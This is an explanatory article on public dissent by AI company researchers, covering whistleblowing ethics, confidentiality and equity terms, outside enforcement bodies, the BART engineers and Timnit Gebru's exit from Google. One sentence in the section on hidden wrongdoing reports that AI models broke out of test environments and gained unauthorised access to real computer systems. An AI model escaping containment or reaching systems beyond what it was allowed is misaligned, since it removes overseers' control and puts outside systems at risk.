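# Public dissent by researchers at AI companies: open letters, whistleblowing, protest resignations and outside pressure

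## The people, the contracts and the ways to object

Public dissent by researchers at AI companies occurs when people who build or study artificial intelligence openly object to what their employers do with it. Since 2018 researchers have accused Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others of suppressing research, silencing critics, breaking pledges or risking catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, and published his reasons on the social network X. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios, that he had been at the company for four months and that staff wait six for their first shares. He therefore had to choose between speaking out at once and waiting two more months for his shares.

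Most of the people in these disputes work, or worked, for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. Some of the dissenters trained models, while others tested them for dangerous abilities, studied their effects on the public or worked on policy. They often see test results and internal arguments that outsiders cannot, but seldom have the authority to stop a release.

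### Five acts under one name

The management scholars Near and Miceli defined whistleblowing in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to someone who may be able to act. Bok's *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980) had already included neglect that threatens the public interest. For AI, it is useful to define whistleblowing broadly, as the disclosure of wrongdoing or serious danger to someone able to act on it. But people use the word for at least five different acts, which carry different risks.

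An internal complaint goes through a channel inside the company, such as a manager, a hotline or the board. Scholars have long disagreed about whether this is whistleblowing. Near and Miceli counted it, partly because an employee who goes over a supervisor's head challenges the chain of command. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* uses the plainer name in its title, and warns that where organisations punish such reports, bad practices typically get worse until someone goes to the press or a government agency. Even where a channel exists, it may offer little protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25 percent for its "speak-up culture". The company's safety framework let any employee raise concerns about violations, but guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. Retaliation here means dismissal, demotion, legal threats or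 other harm done to someone for raising a concern.

A researcher can report a concern confidentially to a regulator or another public official. This takes the matter outside the company without making it public, and colleagues may never learn who made the report. It is the form of dissent most likely to count as a protected disclosure, a report for which the law protects the person who made it from retaliation. That protection depends on who made the report, what it said and who received it.

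In a leak to the press, an employee gives a journalist non-public information, usually on condition of anonymity. The information can reach the public within hours, but leaking it usually breaches a contract, and the source has little control over how the journalist uses it.

An open letter carries several signatures and addresses an employer, a government or the public. Signing as a group gives the signatories some protection and makes the complaint harder to dismiss as one person's grudge. But the letters are often vague, because a text that a dozen people can safely sign will rarely describe a particular meeting or failed test. When thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter in 2024, Platformer complained in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the letter came with few specific allegations, but acknowledged that the signatories' contracts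 might be the reason.

In a protest resignation, an employee leaves and publicly says that the employer's conduct is the reason. The employee does not need to reveal any confidential information. People who resign this way give up their salary, their knowledge of what happens next inside the company and, often, any further influence there. Leaving or criticising in a way that probably ends that influence is called bridge-burning.

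One dispute can involve several of these acts in turn. Near and Miceli broke whistleblowing into four decisions. The employee decides whether the conduct is wrong, then whether to report it; the organisation decides whether to stop the conduct, then whether to punish the employee. If a complaint inside the company fails, the sequence can begin again outside it. It can also begin again if the employee is punished and reports the retaliation.

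### Hidden wrongdoing and admitted danger

Coxon revealed no hidden wrongdoing. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Much of the danger was already public. The Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) recalls that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

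If an engineer found that managers had hidden a failed safety test, a single document might reveal it to the public, and the company would then have to explain itself. When a company already admits the danger, there is no such document to find, and the dispute is over how large the risk is and whether a private company should be taking it. An insider can offer informed judgement on those questions, but the employer can agree with much of it and carry on.

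Near and Miceli would not have counted some objections of this second sort as whistleblowing. On their account, an employee who merely dislikes conduct that the organisation's members and society accept as within its authority is engaging in some other form of dissent. They also conceded that legitimacy depends on who is judging. This makes their test rather weak here, because the two sides disagree about whether AI companies can legitimately take such risks.

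In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted that many existing whistleblower protections focus on violations of the law. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk without breaking any law. They suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of good-faith reports. The ethical case for going public also depends on how serious the harm is and how strong the evidence is.

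### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual starting point for thinking about these choices is *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, by the economist Albert Hirschman (1970). People can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving, which he calls exit, or by speaking up to get the problem fixed, which he calls voice. Loyalty can keep a member from leaving at the first disappointment and move her to push for change, though some people stay and keep quiet. The possibility of exit gives voice much of its force, since a manager who would struggle to replace a researcher has a reason to listen to her. Once she leaves, she loses that leverage, and her departure may also weaken the colleagues who agreed with her. Hirschman pointed to Nigeria's railways and to public schools, which lost their most effective critics when the customers who cared most about quality left.

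A protest resignation combines exit and voice. Hirschman distinguished emigrants who stopped caring about the place they had left from people who left so conspicuously that their departure came close to voice. A passenger who gives up on a bad railway no longer suffers from it, but a researcher who believes that AI could kill everyone would expect to face the same danger after quitting, unless her departure changed what the company, its rivals or a government does.

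### What binds the researcher

In every US state except Montana, most private employment is at will, meaning either side may end it at any time, for almost any reason or none. Montana requires good cause once a probationary period is over. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government and gives no general protection against a private employer. Contracts can limit dismissal, courts in most states treat some dismissals as unlawful because they violate public policy, and various statutes forbid retaliation for certain kinds of report. Outside those exceptions, a company may dismiss a researcher because her public criticism embarrassed it.

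A confidentiality agreement is a contract not to reveal the employer's non-public information. Staff normally sign one when they join, and it usually outlasts the job. At an AI company it may cover model designs, unpublished test results and internal debates about a release. An employer that suspects a breach can sue for damages or ask a judge to forbid further disclosure. Federal law makes some exceptions. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, for instance, lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Uncertainty about what they may disclose can be enough to keep people silent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may fear a breach of contract even when they talk to outside reviewers who are checking whether the company follows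 its own safety rules. It recommends that managers explain exactly what the agreements cover.

A non-disparagement agreement goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it forbids criticism of the employer even when the criticism rests on public information. Employers commonly ask departing employees to sign one in return for severance pay. If a company publishes a safety report and a former employee thinks the tests in it were too short, a non-disparagement agreement could stop her from saying so, while a confidentiality agreement would not, provided she used only published information.

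AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages. Employees who leave normally lose any equity that has not vested. Many companies also set an initial waiting period, called a cliff, before any shares vest.

A hypothetical researcher has a grant of shares worth $2.4 million that vests over four years, which averages $50,000 a month. Nothing vests until the end of month six, when she receives $300,000 worth at once. After that, another $150,000 worth vests every three months.

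- If she leaves at the end of month four, she has no shares. Two more months would have brought her $300,000, plus two months' salary.
- If she leaves at the end of month 22, she keeps the $1.05 million that had vested by month 21. By not waiting for the next date, in month 24, she gives up $150,000.

So leaving two months before the cliff forfeits twice as much as leaving two months before a later vesting date. If the share price doubles before she can sell, every figure doubles too. At-will employment adds to the risk, because a researcher who speaks out in month four and tries to stay until month six may be dismissed in month five. Vested shares are normally safer, but OpenAI's exit paperwork at one time put even those at stake for departing staff who declined to promise silence. In the example, such a threat at month 22 would put $1.05 million at risk, seven times the value of the next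 block.

Equity also gives employees who stay an interest in the company's reputation. *Third-party compliance reviews* lists a rising company valuation among the collective rewards that can encourage employees to censor themselves. Coxon made a related argument for his own credibility when he told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's chief rival, but he criticized both companies.

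### What outsiders can compel

Doubt that speaking up will do any good may deter people more than fear of losing money or a job. Near and Miceli cited a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80 percent of respondents ranked the effectiveness of reporting among the two most important factors in deciding whether to report wrongdoing, compared with about 40 percent for protection from retaliation. Federal employees have more job security than AI company employees, so the proportions may not apply to them. Still, a researcher choosing where to take a complaint has good reason to ask what the recipient can force the company to do.

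| Outsider | What it can compel | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress, by letter | Nothing | Nothing |
| A congressional committee, by subpoena | Documents and testimony | A legitimate legislative purpose and approval under the committee's rules |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission | Documents and testimony; penalties for breaches of securities law | A possible breach, such as misleading investors |
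| A state attorney general with power over charities | Records; through a court, protection of charitable assets | A charity or charitable assets within the state's reach |
| A court | Evidence through discovery; binding orders | A lawsuit by someone with the right to bring it |
| The press | Nothing | A source or a document |

A company can legally ignore a letter from members of Congress, though refusing can look bad and a committee may follow up. A subpoena is a legal demand, and a private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse anyone from complying. If the company still refuses, the committee's chamber can refer the matter for prosecution or ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and either can take months. Members of the minority party usually cannot issue a subpoena on their own.

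The Securities and Exchange Commission is the federal regulator that protects investors. It can act against fraud by private companies that sell shares, and its rules forbid using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. It has no general power to order longer safety tests, so a researcher who goes to it has to connect the safety complaint to securities law, for example by showing that the company falsely told investors it had taken certain precautions.

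State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court to keep a charity's assets serving its stated purpose. This gives them unusual power over OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Google is an ordinary business, so they lack this power over it, though they can enforce other laws against it.

Courts have the strongest tools, provided that someone has a case to bring. During discovery, before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A judge can order a company to act or to stop, and can punish disobedience as contempt. But much of the evidence may stay sealed to protect trade secrets, and an arbitration clause in an employment contract can send the dispute to a private arbitrator instead. People outside the lawsuit can ask to file an amicus brief, which presents facts or arguments to the judge but gives them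 no right to the company's files.

Journalists can't force anyone to answer, but they can bring a complaint to the attention of people with more power. Coxon did much of this himself, with posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. Huamani reported that Senator Bernie Sanders shared Coxon's worries and was planning a bill to pause AI development. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have to do anything unless such a bill became law.

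## When is it right to accuse an employer in public?

A researcher who takes a safety concern to a newspaper usually has to justify doing so, though she would seldom have to justify taking it to her manager. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, finds that disclosure through the media raises more ethical questions than a report inside the organisation or to a supervisory authority. Someone who goes public usually breaks a promise to keep the employer's secrets, may harm innocent colleagues, and may be mistaken. Philosophers mostly accept these as reasons against going public, but disagree about what outweighs them and about whether an employee who is morally permitted to go public ever has a duty to.

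### Preventing serious harm

The business ethicist Richard De George gave what became the standard answer in an article about the Ford Pinto, a small American car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and burn in a rear-end collision. De George did not want engineers to think that they had to be moral heroes. In a large company, he argued, their role is not usually to set policy or to decide how much risk is acceptable. He therefore separated what an engineer may do from what she must do. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the passage. Engineers may go public about a product's safety if three conditions hold:

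1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have made their concerns known to their superiors.
3. If their immediate superiors did not satisfy them, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong.
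5. There is strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the harm.

An engineer who has watched a part fail, complained all the way up to the board and kept no records may therefore go public, but has no duty to. The bar for permission is rather low, because someone who is sincerely mistaken about a danger will believe she meets the first three conditions, and none of them requires her to show anyone proof.

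Later versions of the list are looser in places. In TU Delft's course *Dealing with Ethical Dilemmas in Professional Engineering*, the engineer need only have access to the evidence, and needs good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable losses. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* covers a firm's policies as well as its products, and harm to employees and bystanders as well as customers. Both changes matter for an AI researcher, who may know where the company keeps the results of a failed test without having a copy, and may be worried by a decision about a model that only the company's staff use.

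### Avoiding complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, objected that De George's theory does not fit what we know about whistleblowers. The theory treats them as good Samaritans who step in to save others. But we don't normally think that a bystander must wreck her own life to help a stranger, and whistleblowers often suffer badly for speaking up. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. These cases cannot give the rate for whistleblowers in general, since they leave out complaints that nobody recorded. Davis added that many whistleblowers expose wrongdoing that injures nobody, and that many speak too late to prevent anything.

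His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. Boisjoly had warned his managers that the rubber seals in the boosters might fail. After the shuttle broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, he testified to the presidential commission investigating the disaster. Davis counted this testimony as a classic case of whistleblowing, though it came too late to save the crew. One could reply that Boisjoly prevented a different harm, the falsification of an important historical record. Davis thought this reply stretched the word "harm" until it meant little more than "moral wrong".

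*Whistleblowing*, a textbook companion from Oxford University Press, quotes a passage in which Davis bases the whistleblower's duty on "complicity in wrongdoing", not on any power to prevent harm. The same publisher's *Chapter 7 Self Quiz* lists his conditions. On his account, you must reveal what you know if you learned it through your work for an organisation you joined voluntarily, you believe that this otherwise legitimate organisation is doing serious moral wrong, and you believe that your work will contribute to the wrong unless you speak publicly. Those beliefs must also be true and justified, but you don't need to show that speaking will work.

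Davis's account has an obvious difficulty with wrongdoing in another part of the organisation. Suppose a payroll engineer at an AI company finds proof that the testing team has hidden a failed test. She contributes almost nothing to the wrong, so Davis's account gives her little or no duty to reveal it, even though nobody else may be willing to. De George's defenders also reply that Davis misread both the standard theory and the *Challenger* case. Davis himself took the theory to give sufficient conditions for justified whistleblowing, not necessary ones. If the conditions are only sufficient, Boisjoly could have had a duty to testify without meeting them, and his case shows that the theory is incomplete rather than false.

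### Loyalty and accusation

Bok thought that whistleblowers dissent from their colleagues' judgement, breach their loyalty to them and accuse someone of responsibility for the danger, all at once, and that each act brings its own obligations. As dissenters, they should check their facts and ask whether the public will really benefit. Because they are breaching loyalty, they should first try the routes inside the organisation, unless those are useless or there is no time. Because an accusation can ruin an innocent person, they should also be fair to the people they accuse and honest with themselves about their motives.

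Ronald Duska argued that a company is not a proper object of loyalty, so whistleblowing does not conflict with loyalty to an employer. Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, reconstructs his argument from two premises. The first is that loyalty is appropriate only where people must make sacrifices for each other without expecting a reward. The second is that working for a company does not require such sacrifices. Corvino challenges both premises. The first looks too strict, since people are often loyal to friends and teams from whom they expect a good deal in return. The second fits a conventional manufacturer better than a company that recruits people to a mission and asks them to give up other things for it.

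Even if employees owe their employer loyalty, that may not count against going public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whatever a person is loyal to can forfeit that loyalty through serious failure. Larmer argued that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty, since helping an employer stop doing wrong serves its real interests. Managers will rarely agree, and the argument is hard to apply to an accuser who wants the company to close.

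Settling the argument about loyalty would not remove a researcher's other obligations. If Duska is right, a researcher owes her company no special devotion, but if she signed a confidentiality agreement she has still made a promise, and she still owes the truth to the people she accuses.

### Speaking up as part of the job

Most of these writers treat going public as an exceptional act by one troubled individual. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) call this the "Extrema Ratio", or last-resort, family of views. They contrast it with a "Deontic" family, in which reporting wrongdoing is an ordinary duty that goes with a position in an organisation. Their book, *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, defends a version of the second view. On this view, people who hold positions in an institution must be able to answer to one another for how they use the powers of those positions,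 and reporting a colleague's abuse of power is one way the institution corrects itself. Their *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* therefore places the main responsibility for oversight on an institution's own members.

On this view, a tester who reports that a manager skipped a required test is doing her job, and the company ought to provide a channel that makes such reports routine. This seems right for internal reports, but it helps less when the board itself has approved the conduct, because nobody left inside the company can correct it. Ceva and Bocchiola suggest combining both families of views, so the last-resort tests would presumably apply in that case. Their account also fits public agencies more easily than private companies, whose managers can reply that they answer to shareholders and the law.

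### Uncertain, secret and admitted dangers

De George was thinking of a car already on the road. Bok was more explicit about timing, and thought that risks far in the future lack the immediacy that makes an alarm compelling and are hard to pin on particular people. She would have counted a warning about defects in a working rapid-transit system as whistleblowing, but not a warning about possible problems in a system far from complete. Many warnings about AI are of the second kind. Yet Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that catastrophic risks could emerge long before a company releases a model, while its staff are using it, so someone who waits for the harm to become certain may wait too long.

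Some American whistleblower laws protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a possible government effort to build AI that can do most work as well as people, warns that such a danger could be hard to prove because the nature and timing of AI risks are hard to determine in advance. It cites a suggestion to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

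This test and De George's can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an accident that would kill 100,000 people at 2 percent. She thinks going public has a 10 percent chance of forcing the company to adopt a fix that would halve the risk. On average, disclosure would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and save 100 lives. De George gives her no duty to speak, despite this considerable expected benefit, because she has no strong evidence that disclosure "will in fact prevent" the accident. By her own estimate, there is a 90 percent chance that it would change nothing. But if a colleague puts the chance of the accident at one in 50,000, the same calculation gives an expected benefit of a tenth of a life, which would hardly justify breaking a serious promise.

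Experts on AI risk disagree by margins of that size. No document will convince every reasonable observer that a forecast is correct, and on Davis's theory a researcher who cannot be sure her belief is true cannot be sure she has a duty. The problem is much smaller when the accusation concerns conduct, because people who disagree widely about the chance of disaster can still agree on whether a company ran the test it had promised to run. A researcher who can frame her complaint this way has a stronger case, although the conduct may be a minor part of what worries her.

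The evidence that would persuade outsiders is often confidential. Transformer reports that executives fear staff might release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, and some test results could also help an attacker. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argues that well-designed protections can avoid the trade-secret problem. A researcher can sometimes reduce it herself by giving the documents to a regulator and telling the public only what kind of failure they describe. The public then has to take much of the accusation on trust, which is a real drawback when the company denies it.

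De George's conditions fit worst when the company openly admits the danger. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a senior colleague largely agreed with him. Complaining to superiors who already agree is close to pointless, and publishing what they have already said reveals little. Davis's account handles the case somewhat better. If Coxon was right that building these systems is a serious wrong, training them made him complicit. But resigning may have been enough to end his complicity, and much of what he published was a judgement rather than a secret learned at work. A critic in his position needs less justification, as long as he reveals nothing confidential. He should still be accurate about the risk and fair to the people he criticises.

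### What the professional codes require

Many of the people who build AI could join the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international computing society. Its 2018 code of ethics requires members to report signs of system risks that might result in harm. If leaders do not act to reduce those risks, the code says it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". It also warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", so members should assess the situation carefully before they report.

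Under the ACM code, members should also keep information confidential unless it is evidence of a violation of the law, of the organisation's rules or of the code itself, and even then they should disclose it only to appropriate authorities. This supports a report to a regulator more than a leak. Another provision calls for "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. A researcher could cite that provision against an employer that admits it does not know how its next model will behave.

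Under the shorter code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), members agree to hold public safety paramount and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". They also agree not to injure other people's reputations by false or malicious actions, and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation of the code. Unlike De George, the code does not require members to exhaust internal channels first, but it also does not specify whom they should tell.

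These promises bind only members. The ACM can expel someone who breaks its code, but an AI company can employ people who have never joined, and neither society can order a company to rehire a fired engineer.

### Three engineers at BART

In the 1970s a group of engineers found out how useful such a code was in practice. In 1967 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a commuter railway around San Francisco, had given Westinghouse a $26 million contract to build an automatic train control system. In *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Unger used letters, memos and press reports to reconstruct what happened next. Starting in April 1969, Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, sent his superiors five written warnings. In one he predicted that, in full operation, a system failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee, a programmer who worked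 with him, got vague answers and a warning not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, complained about the testing with no more success.

In November 1971 the three engineers took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Helix told the press about the controversy, and in February 1972 the board voted, by ten to two in most accounts, to back the management. Managers then worked out who had talked to Helix. In early March they told the three to resign or be fired, and fired them when they refused to resign. Hjortsvang told Friedlander, who covered BART for *IEEE Spectrum*, that the general manager had accused them of disloyalty. Hjortsvang said they had gone to Helix as a last attempt to get the management's attention, and that he had thought publicity would be the worst thing for their proposals. The engineers had followed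 the route that De George would later recommend, and they lost their jobs without having chosen to go public.

BART began carrying passengers on September 11, 1972. Three weeks later, a short circuit in a transistor corrupted a speed command, and a train sped up when it should have slowed down. It overran the Fremont station, injuring several people. Several independent studies broadly confirmed the engineers' concerns. Their warning had not prevented the crash, but it had led to an investigation by the state legislature. BART later spent millions of dollars more on the system, and Unger judged that it had become very good.

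Bruder had asked the California Society of Professional Engineers for help the day before the board met. A local chapter investigated, and the society sent a critical report to the state senate. According to Unger's encyclopedia entry, *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, some of the society's officers then accused the chapter of unethical conduct, citing a rule in the code of ethics against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and praised the chapter, but by the end of 1972 the society had dropped out of the case, apparently under pressure from members who worked for BART's main contractors. Anderson, who had helped to lead the inquiry, asked in *Ethical professionals without support* (1974) whether professional societies as then constituted could protect engineers who put public safety first, and concluded that they "probably" could not.

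The engineers sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975, after pressure from its committee on the social implications of technology, the IEEE filed an amicus brief, an early example of a profession backing dissenters in court. The IEEE took no position on the facts. It argued that every engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten term that the engineer will protect public safety, so an employer who fires an engineer for doing so breaks the contract. If the judge had accepted this, a code of ethics would have gained some legal force, even against employers that had never agreed to it.

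The judge never ruled on the argument. Shortly after the IEEE filed its brief, BART offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000, and the engineers took it. They were short of money and unsure of winning, partly because they had falsely denied to their managers that they were behind Helix's intervention. The lie was understandable, given what happened when the managers found out. But it weakened an otherwise strong case and deprived other engineers of a possible precedent, though lawyers have used the brief's ideas in later cases. The three engineers took between one and two years to re-establish their careers.

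In 1978 the IEEE gave them an award and $750 each, and set up a procedure to help members whose careers suffered because they had followed its code. But its board began to end its ethics support in about 1998, according to a member's account on ETHW, *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*.

### Five questions to ask of an accusation

The philosophers disagree about when someone has a duty to speak, but most of what they and the codes ask about a particular accusation comes down to five questions:

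- How serious is the harm, and how likely?
- How good is the evidence, and can anyone outside the company check it?
- What did the person try inside the company first, and how did the company respond?
- Did the disclosure reveal more, or accuse more people, than it needed to?
- What realistic chance did it have of changing anything?

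## Google and Timnit Gebru, 2020 to 2021

Timnit Gebru helped lead a team at Google that studied the social harms of AI until December 2, 2020, when her employment ended in a dispute over a research paper. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. Gebru was already well known for a 2018 study with the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. They found that commercial programs for detecting gender in photographs of faces were nearly perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers.

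Gebru's disagreements with Google began long before the paper. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), published in Wired, recounts that before she joined in September 2018, she signed a letter against Project Maven, Google's contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Within months of joining, she was complaining to Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, about the treatment of women. In 2019 she, her co-leader Margaret Mitchell and two colleagues circulated a document listing further concerns. Gebru was promoted and Mitchell got a new supervisor, but both women grew more frustrated with the company's culture.

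### The paper and the order to retract it

In September 2020 Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began a paper on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing. Google already used one, BERT, in its search engine. Mitchell, three other members of the Ethical AI team and a graduate student joined Gebru and Bender on the paper. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", surveyed earlier research and contained no new experiments.

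MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four main risks of large language models raised in the draft paper. Training the models used a great deal of electricity, and one earlier study estimated that a particular training method would emit as much carbon dioxide as five average American cars over their lifetimes. The training data was too large to check properly for racist or sexist language. The money and effort going into ever larger models might have produced more if spent on smaller, carefully chosen datasets. Because the models wrote so fluently, people could use them to mislead others. An academic who saw the submitted paper told Simonite it was "middle of the road".

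Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7, and Google approved it the next day, according to Vice. She had told Dean and the communications department about it. Dean replied that it was not his area but he "would definitely learn from reading it".

In late November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. She told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her until November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing criticisms of the paper and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. By Gebru's account, the document called the paper too bleak and said Google had engineered its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems. It suggested no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. On Monday, November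 30, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would comply.

### Two emails

Gebru sent two emails the next day. In the first, she told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team was stable.

The second email went to an internal list called Brain Women and Allies, and Platformer published the full text in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told her colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She complained that women made up only about 14 percent of the organisation's hires that year, and that leaders faced no consequences for it. She described the order to retract the paper as "silencing marginalized voices", and suggested thinking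 about ways to apply pressure from outside. Her example was the Congressional Black Caucus, which she credited with making technology companies report their diversity figures.

On the evening of December 2, Kacholia rejected the deal. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google cut off Gebru's account while she was on holiday.

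### Did she resign?

Dean told staff that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, and that Google respected "her decision to resign". Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru told Bloomberg she had offered to leave after a transition period. Bengio, her manager, did not know of any resignation.

Vice reported that California law treats a worker in this position as fired, which slightly overstates the law. *Voluntary Quit VQ 135*, California EDD's guidance on unemployment benefits, classifies employees as discharged if they announce a leaving date and lose wages because their employer ends the job sooner. In one case, a woman gave notice for November 15, her employer let her work only until October 31, and the appeals board ruled that the employer had discharged her. Gebru had not named a date, and the rule is used to decide who gets benefits, not whether an employer behaved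 properly.

The reasoning still fits Gebru's case fairly well. She expected to keep working for a while, but Google decided that she would not. Kacholia also cited Gebru's conduct as a reason, which an employer does not need if it is only accepting a resignation. "Fired" is therefore the better word, though Gebru had herself raised the possibility of leaving.

### Did the paper break the rules?

Dean's procedural complaint was that Gebru's team had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks for review. He acknowledged that the paper had been approved, but said the team had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' feedback. Employees who had organised a worldwide walkout over sexual harassment in 2018 replied that, by their figures, most approvals came just before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. If those figures are right, Gebru's team may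 well have broken the two-week rule, but Google was not enforcing it consistently. Her former colleagues also said that Google applied its review policy "unevenly and discriminatorily", Healthcare IT News reported in *Google CEO weighs in on AI ethicist's controversial departure*.

Dean's scientific complaint was that the paper ignored relevant research. He wrote that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work on making them more efficient, and that it raised the problem of bias without considering recent attempts to reduce it. The draft that MIT Technology Review saw had 128 references and mentioned several such efforts, though it argued that they were not enough. Dean may have been right that particular papers were missing, but authors can usually add missing citations in an afternoon, and Bender said that she was open to adding more. Nicolas Le Roux,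 a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference later accepted the paper.

Google had been tightening its review of research for months. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) describes a process that staff said began in June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or bias in Google's own services. A manager told researchers writing a paper on systems that recommend online content to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The draft warned that such systems could promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published version said that they could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and no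 longer mentioned any Google products. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this process.

### An ultimatum or censorship?

Gebru's critics can make a good case without defending everything Google did. An employer may decide what is published under its name. Gebru asked for the identities of everyone consulted about the paper, although academic journals routinely keep reviewers anonymous to let them be frank. She said she would leave if she did not get them. On the same day, Gebru, who managed a team, told a large group of colleagues that their work on diversity was pointless. Google later said managers had withheld the written feedback because they feared she would circulate it within the company. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm". On this view, Google refused her demand and accepted her offer to leave.

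Her defenders reply that Google issued the first ultimatum. Kacholia had ordered Gebru to retract an approved paper within about a week because of objections from people Kacholia would not name. Anonymous reviewers at a journal still provide written comments and usually a chance to revise. The order also allowed the paper to go ahead if the names of Google employees were removed, which would have separated Google from the criticism without correcting any scientific error. The criticism concerned a technology that Google was building into search, its main source of income. An employee familiar with the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising.

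Gebru's defenders have the stronger argument about the paper. Google approved it before objecting to it, and kept the objections from Gebru, who could have answered them. A company can reasonably refuse to put its name to weak work, but that explains neither decision. There is less evidence about motive. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the final decision, but Simonite could not establish who had wanted the paper stopped or why, and some people at Google suspected a turf war with other teams working on responsible AI. Gebru's critics have a stronger case about her departure, because she had said she would leave if Google refused her terms, and Google did not have to accept them. Even some colleagues who thought she had behaved badly considered the company's response clumsy.

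### The petition and the team's demands

An open letter in support of Gebru appeared almost at once. By the morning of December 4 it had more than 1,400 signatures, nearly 600 of them from Google staff (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). The signatories wanted Dean and the others responsible to explain to the Ethical AI team how they had rejected the paper. They also wanted a public explanation and an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom". A few days later Vice reported 2,040 signatures from Google staff and 2,658 from academics and other outside supporters. By mid-December more than 2,600 Google staff had signed.

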